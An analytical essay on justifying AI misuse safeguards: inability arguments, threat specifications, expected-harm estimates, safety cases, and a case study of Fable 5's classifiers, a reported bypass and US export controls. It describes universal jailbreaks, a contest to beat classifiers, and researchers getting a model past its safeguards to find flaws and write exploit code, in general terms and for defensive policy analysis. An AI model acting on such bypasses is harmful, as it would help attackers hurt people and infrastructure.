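After a developer has tested its model and made its best guess about the next one's capabilities, it still has to justify its chosen level of protection. It can argue that the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, specify the attacker its safeguards have to stop, or estimate the harm and compare it with a limit. It can also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These methods differ in how much they rely on forecasts and how soon their conclusions go out of date.

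### Arguing that the model can't help

AI companies used to justify most releases by arguing that their models couldn't do anything dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says companies implicitly relied on low test scores for this. For example, a model that can't pass a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon.

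This inability argument is attractive because a model that can't help with misuse needs no special safeguards, so nobody bears any burden. The developer uses test results from a finished model to reach a yes-or-no answer. But the answer holds only for that model, with the tools and computing power the testers gave it. A stronger model, or the same model with better tools, needs a new argument.

Models have also quickly come close to human experts on the tests. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial with novices showed, but the developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence of safety.

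Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments, which hold that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, would fail within a year. That May, Anthropic found that it could not rule out this danger for Claude Opus 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that people who used Opus 4 in Anthropic's biology trial scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its warning level. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above or below that level.

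A run of failures is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, as below 5%, because it completed none of 10 attempts. But a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of failing ten times in a row:

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

By that standard, testers would need 59 failed attempts in a row to rule out a 5% success rate. They would also have to match an attacker's budget, because raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

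Developers still use the inability argument for the next threshold up. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology but said its tests ruled out Critical. This argument no longer works once a model reaches the higher threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did for cyberattacks. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will work, and Chan thought in early 2025 that companies were "not at all" ready to do so.

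### Naming the attacker to stop

American nuclear power plants have to be able to defeat attackers whose number, training, weapons and tactics are specified by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for the US Congress, uses the official name for this specification, the design basis threat. The NRC uses intelligence about terrorists to set a standard that guards can train for, and inspectors stage mock attacks to see whether the guards meet it.

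The NRC reviews the threat twice a year, but between the late 1970s and 2006 it revised its description of the threat only twice, both times after attacks. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, it added more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a bigger bomb. Plants had until the end of October 2004 to finish the changes, more than three years after the attacks, though the NRC had ordered other security measures in the meantime.

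This approach bases defences on observed threats, and it was slow. The threat description becomes outdated when attackers do something it doesn't include, and for a nuclear plant that could be very late to discover the gap.

The 2003 revision also started a dispute about whether the NRC had based it on the intelligence or on the industry's budget. The NRC's threat analysts wrote a draft and collected comments on it themselves, including from the plants' owners. The owners objected to the inclusion of certain weapons, saying that some would be prohibitively expensive to defend against and that others were typical of a foreign enemy, which the government should deal with. The analysts dropped some of these weapons. The commissioners then removed two more because they judged it unreasonable to expect private guards to defend against them, although the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly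 use them against a plant.

NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds after further study of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. The auditors did not claim otherwise, and found that the number of attackers generally matched the analysts' first recommendation. But they complained that the process made it look as if the industry had decided what it could afford, and that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, speaking for a watchdog group, called the audit "shocking" and accused the industry of inappropriate influence. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later argued in court that the threat shouldn't depend on what a private force can handle.

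The NRC agreed to have a different office collect the industry's comments, but refused to adopt detailed criteria because they could unduly restrict the commissioners (NRC, 2006). It also continued to leave out attacks from the air, which, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), it considered beyond what private guards could reasonably handle. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC added requirements similar to those of 2003 to its general regulations.

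The NRC was right to consider cost. The industry put its spending on security since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites, and no amount of money would let a plant's guards fight off an army. But the NRC combined cost with likelihood, so if a weapon is missing from the description, an outsider can't tell whether terrorists are unlikely to have it or plants would find it too expensive to stop. Somebody else has to deal with the weapon only in the second case. The full description is secret, which makes the problem worse.

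AI developers also name the attacker they intend to stop. Anthropic focuses its ASL-3 misuse protections on people with basic scientific training. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with less than $30,000 in their example safety case. These are reasonable places to start, but a developer should say why it excludes stronger attackers. If it thinks they gain little from AI, it can test that. If it can't stop them, a government needs to know, because the government may have to stop them itself.

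### Putting a price on added harm

Anterola and colleagues, building on two earlier papers, want to replace each company's own wording with thresholds that outsiders can compare. Koessler and co-authors (2024) recommended expected harm as the common measure for misuse, to help set capability thresholds, not to decide releases directly. Murray and co-authors (2025) laid out six steps for estimating expected harm: describe scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the harm without AI, choose tests that indicate the danger, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results.

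For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, excluding AI's contribution. They divide this among ten attack pathways, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks by states on whole countries. Each pathway has its own number of attempts, chance of success and harm per success, which are the three terms of the expected-harm formula.

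In the pathway for ransomware against large companies, 50,000 attempts a year succeed half the time and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. Suppose a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview is open to the public. The calculation adds 10% more attempts, and gives them a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

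The extra harm across all ten pathways totals $67.9 billion a year. The calculation then multiplies each pathway's harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. For instance, publishing the weights doubles the harm. Checking customers' identities keeps out nearly all the unskilled criminals but fewer of the spies, who can pose as a legitimate company.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
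|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues set the limit at $1 billion, based on California's SB-53, which treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than that in damage or kills more than 50 people. That limit is 1.5% of the $67.9 billion in added harm, so safeguards on the public service would have to remove the other 98.5%. This target is the method's most useful result because an auditor could test a company's identity checks and classifiers against it.

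### How much of the cyber figure is assumption

The numbers behind the target are mostly guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say repeatedly. They chose the split between pathways so that it would add up to $500 billion, and they also chose the increases in attempts and the factors for each kind of release. The $500 billion total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the result between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. They don't account for defenders also using AI.

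They are confident only that a public service would exceed the $1 billion limit, which it does for every baseline in that range. But this follows almost directly from their assumptions, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any model that made cybercrime slightly worse would exceed the limit. Unskilled criminals account for $49.65 billion of the total, and most of their crimes are small frauds. SB-53's figure applies to a single incident, so comparing it with a year of phishing losses treats many small crimes as one catastrophe.

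The result also depends very little on what the model can do. If Mythos Preview had failed every run of The Last Ones, the estimate would still be about $49.9 billion. A developer that used this calculation to decide when models became dangerous would have concluded that they were already dangerous long ago.

The estimate may be too low in one respect, because it counts only the extra attempts and assumes that existing attackers succeed no more often than before. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add $32 billion to that pathway instead of $12 billion.

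The figure combines evidence about the present with predictions. Cybercrime already exists and testers have measured the model, but nobody has seen what criminals would do with Mythos Preview if it were on general sale. A better model, a new crime survey or an audit of a safeguard would each make the figure out of date.

Perhaps for these reasons, Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed common threshold on the dollar figure. It would require stronger safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones even once within 100 million tokens and a fixed number of attempts. In April 2026, both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have met this threshold. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, according to its system card, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so withholding the model was its own choice.

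One lucky run could still trigger the proposed threshold, even though the proposal tries to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the kind of interval it uses, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5% would fix this. Models have since beaten AISI's much harder Zero Energy network, so the threshold probably no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Anterola and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed higher thresholds for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks.

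### Why biology gets no number

When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a numerical estimate. Researchers can use thousands of real cases to correct an estimate for ransomware. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has measured the chance of success, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Surveys like the Forecasting Research Institute's can supply expert opinions, but there are no attacks to check them against.

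This problem is worse because an attack must succeed at every stage. Suppose a project has three stages, with chances of success of 50%, 50% and 1%. Its overall chance of success is 0.25%. If AI made the first two stages certain, that chance would rise fourfold to 1%, but it could go no higher unless the last stage also became easier. Most tests cover the stages where lack of information is the obstacle, and provide little evidence about the physical ones.

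If there are two independent routes through the last stage, each with a 1% chance of success, the limit on the overall chance of success is about 2%. A calculation that includes only one route would understate the risk.

Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers the whole process, leaves room for models to improve, and has been independently checked. They describe a possible future threshold, under which stronger safeguards would start if a cautious estimate showed that AI at least doubles the chance of success and that the gain comes from the physical stages, but nobody has the data to apply it. It was reasonable to give no precise figure for biology, since one would have been much more misleading.

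### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical developer that can no longer use the inability argument, because its model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer must instead show that safeguards keep the risk below a set limit.

Experts first write a representative set of the harmful requests an attacker would need to make. Skilled testers then try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many hours each answer takes. The testers have to be more skilled than a typical attacker, and the developer pays them well for succeeding. They can't own shares in the company, because owning shares might tempt them to fail. A separate team works out how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the total.

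The results feed into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. If an attacker needs r answers and would get through Q requests a day with an unprotected model, the time needed with safeguards is:

r/Q + E(r)

Here E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those r answers. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evasion adds 40 days, the attacker has to work for 60 days to have the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then.

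Experts estimate how many attackers try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much harm a success does. The uplift model averages the chance of success across attackers, who persist for different lengths of time, and multiplies it by the number of attempts and the harm per success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model, and the developer compares the remainder with its risk limit.

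The weakest inputs are again the expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some assumptions, such as a fixed number of attempts per year, are false. They suggest choosing pessimistic values, but warn that being too pessimistic would "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. Still, the testers' hours do measure the safeguard, whereas Anterola and colleagues had to guess how much of the harm safety filters would stop.

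### Keeping the estimate current after release

A safeguard can fail even if the model doesn't change, because somebody may publish an easy way around it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers keep working after release, searching the internet and black markets for new techniques as attackers would. The developer then updates its estimate. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

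To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because a novice's project needs time even with full help. The developer therefore only has to forecast one month ahead.

This works only when the harm takes weeks of sustained help, because an attacker who needed only a few answers could finish before the developer noticed the problem. It also requires a hosted model.

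### Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar argument for a real product but gives no overall risk estimate. Anthropic says nobody has solid statistics from which to estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons. It interprets its standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help with such weapons and to place significant obstacles in their way. It doesn't claim to block every route or stop every attempt.

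The argument assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger is then a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public contest with eight harmful questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. The four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's, though partly because contestants moved on as soon as they passed.

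The classifiers Anthropic planned to release were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic checked this with attacks that outsiders had used on an earlier version. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, and the earlier ones blocked 93.1%. This result is reassuring about old attacks but provides little evidence about how the new classifiers will handle attacks designed to beat them.

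Anthropic also relies on quick repairs. In one experiment it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The share of harmless questions the classifier blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

With these repairs, Anthropic expects an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is a large improvement on ordinary models, which have jailbreaks that anyone could find. But at that rate, a 60-day project would still include 6 to 12 days with a working jailbreak, which might be enough time to ask dozens of questions. The attacker would struggle to get help on the day something went wrong, and Anthropic expects the answers to be worse. ASL-3 is therefore well justified as a defence against someone who looks for a jailbreak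 online and gives up, but less so against someone who saves up questions until a jailbreak is available.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would buy a private jailbreak, partly because the company offers up to $26,000 to anyone who reports one. The novice imagined by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, so they could outbid Anthropic by spending nearly all of it. Few novices would do that, but this leaves only a thin margin of safety.

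Anthropic promises to reassess its argument at least once a year and to act within 30 days if it learns of a change that could materially weaken it. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues has a similar one-month limit, but its trigger is a number crossing a set threshold, whereas at Anthropic an official decides whether a change matters. Relying on an official's judgment may be the honest choice for biological weapons until better data exist, but it means outsiders can't easily tell when the argument no longer holds.

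### The same case with present and projected values

An invented case shows how much the required defence depends on whose capabilities go into the calculation. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from water companies. They succeed 2% of the time and each success costs $10 million, so the annual loss is $200 million. A developer decides that its model may add at most $40 million a year to that loss.

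With today's model and no safeguards, there would be 1,200 attempts with a 3% chance of success. The harm would be $360 million, which is $160 million more than without the model. Safeguards may let through a quarter of that added harm, or $40 million. The developer expects next year's model to attract 2,000 attempts and raise the chance of success to 8%. Without safeguards, the harm would then be $1.6 billion, of which the model would add $1.4 billion. To stay within the same $40 million limit, safeguards could let through only 2.9% of the added harm.

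A safety case has to turn those shares into testers' hours. Suppose the share of attackers willing to spend at least t hours on evading safeguards is e^(−t/20), and that the rest do what they would have done without AI. This is simpler than the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, but it works in the same way. The safeguards must then hold for:

t = 20 × ln(added harm ÷ $40 million)

| | Present values | Projected values |
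|---|---|---|
| Added harm without safeguards | $160 million | $1.4 billion |
| Largest share safeguards may let through | 25% | 2.9% |
| Hours an attacker must need to evade them | 28 | 71 |

If testers need 40 hours, the safeguards pass today with about $22 million of added harm. With the same safeguards, next year's model would add about $190 million, nearly five times the limit. The safeguards could also fail sooner if someone published a technique that cut the 40 hours to 20. Today's model would then add $59 million, with no change to the model or the classifier.

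If the developer thinks next year's figures have only a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no change, the average added harm is $780 million. The safeguards then have to hold for 59 hours, still more than twice as long as they would under today's figures.

The required hours rise much more slowly than the harm because each extra 14 hours is assumed to halve the number of attackers who persist. That assumption may be false. Suppose 5% of attackers never give up. With today's model, they add only $8 million of harm, and a slightly stronger classifier keeps the total below the limit. With next year's model, they add $70 million, which exceeds the limit by itself, so no classifier that only delays attackers could meet it. The developer would have to keep these people off the service with identity checks or restrict the model to vetted customers.

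## What too little and too much protection cost

Developers may burden honest users for nothing if they design safeguards for next year's model, or leave people exposed to misuse if they design them for today's. Nobody can forecast well enough to avoid both errors, so the right level of protection depends partly on which error does more harm. Developers and outside testers have quantified some of the harm from too much protection, but estimates of the harm from too little are still mostly guesswork.

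### What honest users lose

The most detailed recent figures are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker Claude model normally answers instead.

At first the classifiers blocked almost all biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate honest users but thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester tried 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exams. The classifiers blocked 43 (36%), while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

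Almost all the blocked questions were about the life sciences or chemistry. Fable 5 refused all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about why natural selection might favour tall giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It answered every question on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

The 36% figure depends on which subjects the tester picked, and most customers don't mainly ask biology exam questions. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no block. Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample. A classifier that blocked 82% of high-school biology questions would block all 15 about one time in twenty. But the test is good evidence that the first classifiers couldn't distinguish a school lesson from weapons research.

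In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The classifier still stops Fable 5 from answering questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Counting blocked requests therefore understates the remaining harm to legitimate users, because a pupil's question about giraffes counts as much as a vaccine researcher's question about a virus.

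Anthropic defends the block by saying it would otherwise have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Comparing the block with a delay is fair, because someone who wanted the model for accounting software got it sooner and lost nothing when Anthropic blocked biology requests.

Security professionals lost more of their daily work. Anthropic says Fable 5 blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, as well as bug bounties and exploit writing. It also deliberately blocks many low-risk tasks as a safety margin. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. But *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company had also decided to let the model look for software flaws, so part of the reduction came from that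 decision rather than from a more accurate classifier.

The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards hinder programmers. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test, Fable 5.1 completed 55.8% of the tasks and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, completed 60.9%. The safeguards may therefore have prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do, although some of the gap could be chance.

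Classifiers also use computing power. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an early set added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, and a year later it described a design that needed much less. Other burdens are harder to quantify. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. Outsiders can't measure the effects of safeguards they don't know about. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's use for AI research and dropped the policy after researchers accused the company of sabotage.

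### The restriction of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It pointed out that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also warned that the same standard, applied to every company, would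 stop nearly all new releases.

The government's account is different. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy cites another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation.

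On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", in a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

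### Whether the response fitted the danger

Anthropic says the bypass let people do very little that they couldn't already do. It gave the same problems to other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

Nearly 80 security executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a security expert who defended the company, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, the bypass gave access to abilities at the edge of what Fable 5's classifiers guarded, but not to the ones that made the model dangerous.

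Administration officials contradicted this account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had compared, while the officials were anonymous and offered no public evidence. Anthropic also says that the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which would be odd if the original ones had just failed completely.

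Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and said they didn't need to. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), for its technical evaluations and whether other models had the same ability. They were right to ask, because without an answer to the second question nobody can work out how much harm the order could have prevented.

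The best argument for the government is that on 12 June it didn't know how far the bypass went. Anthropic could restore a hosted model at any time, so a short suspension would do fairly little harm while the government found out. That argument supports a suspension of a few days, which should have been enough to try the same problems on other models, but it gets weaker with each week after that. It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted organisations were using that model without most of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards made no difference to them.

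The suspension itself also harmed security. The legal scholar Peter Swire, who compares it with the American restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s, told Scientific American that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their systems with the best AI available. In the earlier example of a four-month adaptation buffer, delaying a fix by two weeks would leave about 42% of machines exposed when attackers caught up, instead of 35%. The real harm was probably smaller, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and defenders could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. The suspension also did political damage. Bracy quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals in his country had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

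In September, less than three months after the order, Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws. It still blocked users from writing exploits, so it didn't allow everything that Amazon's researchers had obtained. But finding flaws was most of what they had obtained, and Anthropic, under White House scrutiny, now considered that safe enough for the public. On the public evidence, the June response was out of proportion to this particular bypass.

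### Why the other error leaves fewer traces

Too much protection is easier to detect than too little. A user whose question is blocked sees a message and can complain, and testers can count the blocked questions in an afternoon. But someone whose hospital loses its records to ransomware usually doesn't know whether the attackers used AI or whether a better classifier would have stopped them.

Rare disasters are even harder to account for. Suppose a safeguard eliminates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It is worth $10 million a year on average, but a company that dropped it would most likely see only the savings for decades. As the arithmetic on quiet years showed, that clean record would be almost no evidence that dropping the safeguard was safe.

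The harm also falls mostly on people who never chose to use the model. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, lists hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure among the likely targets of AI-enabled attacks. When one of them fails, patients and residents bear most of the loss. A developer whose safeguards are too strict loses customers, so it suffers from that mistake much sooner than it does from weak safeguards.

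The Fable 5 episode changed this a little, because Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales over a weak point in its safeguards. Techzine, a trade publication that called the American response "outsized", thought it had also frightened OpenAI into releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. That gives companies a reason to take safeguards more seriously. But Anthropic lost those sales over an embarrassing bypass, and there is no public sign that anyone was hurt. If governments punish companies for the bypasses that make headlines, companies will work hardest on preventing those, and may discourage outsiders from reporting them.

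### A rule for unequal errors

The newsvendor model is a standard way in operations research to choose a quantity when having too little is worse than having too much. It is named after a seller who has to order the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The model applies to safeguards if the developer can assign a probability to each possible threat level.

Suppose the level is the number of hours that safeguards must hold out against a skilled attacker. Each hour of protection below what the threat turns out to require costs U, and each unnecessary hour costs O. The developer gets the lowest average cost by protecting up to this quantile of the possible threat levels:

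U / (U + O)

If U is nine times O, the developer should protect up to the 90th percentile, which leaves a 10% chance that its safeguards will be too weak.

To see why, suppose the threat is equally likely to require any level of protection from 0 to 100 hours, U is $9 million and O is $1 million. If a developer's safeguards hold for 50 hours, adding another hour has a 50% chance of saving $9 million and a 50% chance of wasting $1 million. The expected saving is $4.5 million and the expected waste is $0.5 million, so the hour is worth adding. At 90 hours, another hour has a 10% chance of saving $9 million and a 90% chance of wasting $1 million. The expected saving and waste are both $0.9 million, so the developer should stop there.

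The next table shows how the answer changes with the ratio of the two costs. The last column replaces the equally likely levels with a long-tailed range that has the same midpoint of 50 hours but allows for a small chance of much higher levels. (It is a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.)

| U compared with O | Protect up to | Hours, if 0 to 100 are equally likely | Hours, with a long tail |
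|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25th percentile | 25 | 25 |
| Equal | 50th percentile | 50 | 50 |
| 3 times | 75th percentile | 75 | 98 |
| 9 times | 90th percentile | 90 | 180 |
| 99 times | 99th percentile | 99 | 512 |

A developer that protects against the middle of its range of forecasts is treating too little and too much protection as equally harmful. If too little protection does more harm, the developer should prepare for a threat worse than the one it thinks most likely. So even someone who expects next year's misuse to look much like this year's can have good reason to want stronger safeguards than this year's misuse requires. When blocking honest work does more harm than the misuse would, as may be true of spam, the developer should protect less than its middle forecast suggests.

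The level of protection chosen also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose U is nine times O for society, but the company bears only a tenth of the harm from misuse and the full burden of excessive safeguards. For the company, U is then only 0.9 times O, so it would protect up to the 47th percentile instead of the 90th. In practice, customers bear some of the burden of excessive safeguards, which narrows the gap, but a company acting in its own interest would still usually choose too low a level. This is a better argument for outside rules than any forecast of catastrophe, because it holds even if the company is honest and its forecasts are good.

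### Where the rule breaks down

The table shows how much the developer's choice depends on the probabilities. Two developers who agree on the middle forecast and that U is 99 times O could still choose differently, one 99 hours and the other 512, because they disagree about the tail. If they thought U and O were equal, that disagreement wouldn't affect their choice. The rule is therefore least reliable for the most serious threats, where U is highest and the evidence about rare cases is weakest. A developer can base its range on measured trends in cybersecurity, but the experts' estimates for biological attacks differed so widely that a 99th percentile would be close to a guess.

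Catastrophic losses cause another problem for the formula, which treats every missing hour as equally harmful. A slightly weak safeguard might lead to no harm for years and then let through the one person who starts an epidemic. If U were a million times O, the developer would have to protect up to the 99.9999th percentile, and nobody can say what that level is. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss from which society might not recover. A developer in this position would do better to offer the ability only to vetted users than to argue about percentiles. Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked.

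And a newspaper seller orders once a day and can't change the order at noon. The developer of a hosted model can.

### What a developer can undo

If U and O are costs per month, the rule can account for how long an error lasts before the developer corrects it. Suppose U is again nine times O. The developer of a hosted model notices and repairs a weak safeguard within a month, but needs two months to relax one that is too strict, about as long as Anthropic took to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier. Too little protection then costs 9 × 1 and too much costs 1 × 2. The ratio is 4.5, so the developer should protect up to the 82nd percentile.

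Another developer, with the same view of the danger, is about to publish a model's weights. If its protection is too weak, attackers can exploit that for the 24 months or so that they keep using the model. If it is too cautious, it loses two months, because it can still publish after that. The losses are now 9 × 24 and 1 × 2, a ratio of 108, so the developer should protect up to the 99th percentile. With the long-tailed threat in the table, the hosted model's safeguards would have to hold for about 124 hours and the published model's for about 530. Since anyone can strip the refusals out of a downloaded model, the second developer will rarely have a safeguard that good, and should usually withhold the weights until other defences are ready.

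The hosted developer's advantage depends on noticing the weakness quickly. If the developer takes a year to discover somebody's private way past its safeguards, the ratio rises to 54 and the developer should protect up to the 98th percentile, almost as high as for published weights. This is a decent argument for Anthropic's unpopular rule of keeping data for 30 days. Anthropic has since designed a system in which business customers store the data themselves, which should keep the monitoring in place but make it less of a burden for them.

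Changing a safeguard doesn't undo harm already done, so even a month of exposure may be too long if an attacker needs only one useful answer from the model.

These examples favour starting with strict safeguards when a hosted model might be very dangerous, provided that the developer later relaxes them. Fable 5 is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards after about eight weeks and its cyber safeguards after twelve. But millions of customers were pressing Anthropic to do so. Professional biologists are a much smaller group, and by September only the first few had access to Mythos 5.1 through a vetting programme run with the US government.

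A developer could decide when to loosen its safeguards by tracking what people can do without its model. Anthropic includes this test in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

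By that test, some of the strictest cyber safeguards may not stay useful for long. Techzine expected models as capable as Mythos to be available without safeguards "in just a few years", but GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on one browser test by August. Attackers can now get that skill from a downloadable model, so blocking it in a hosted model mostly inconveniences defenders. Safeguards can still keep attackers from using skills that no downloadable model has yet.
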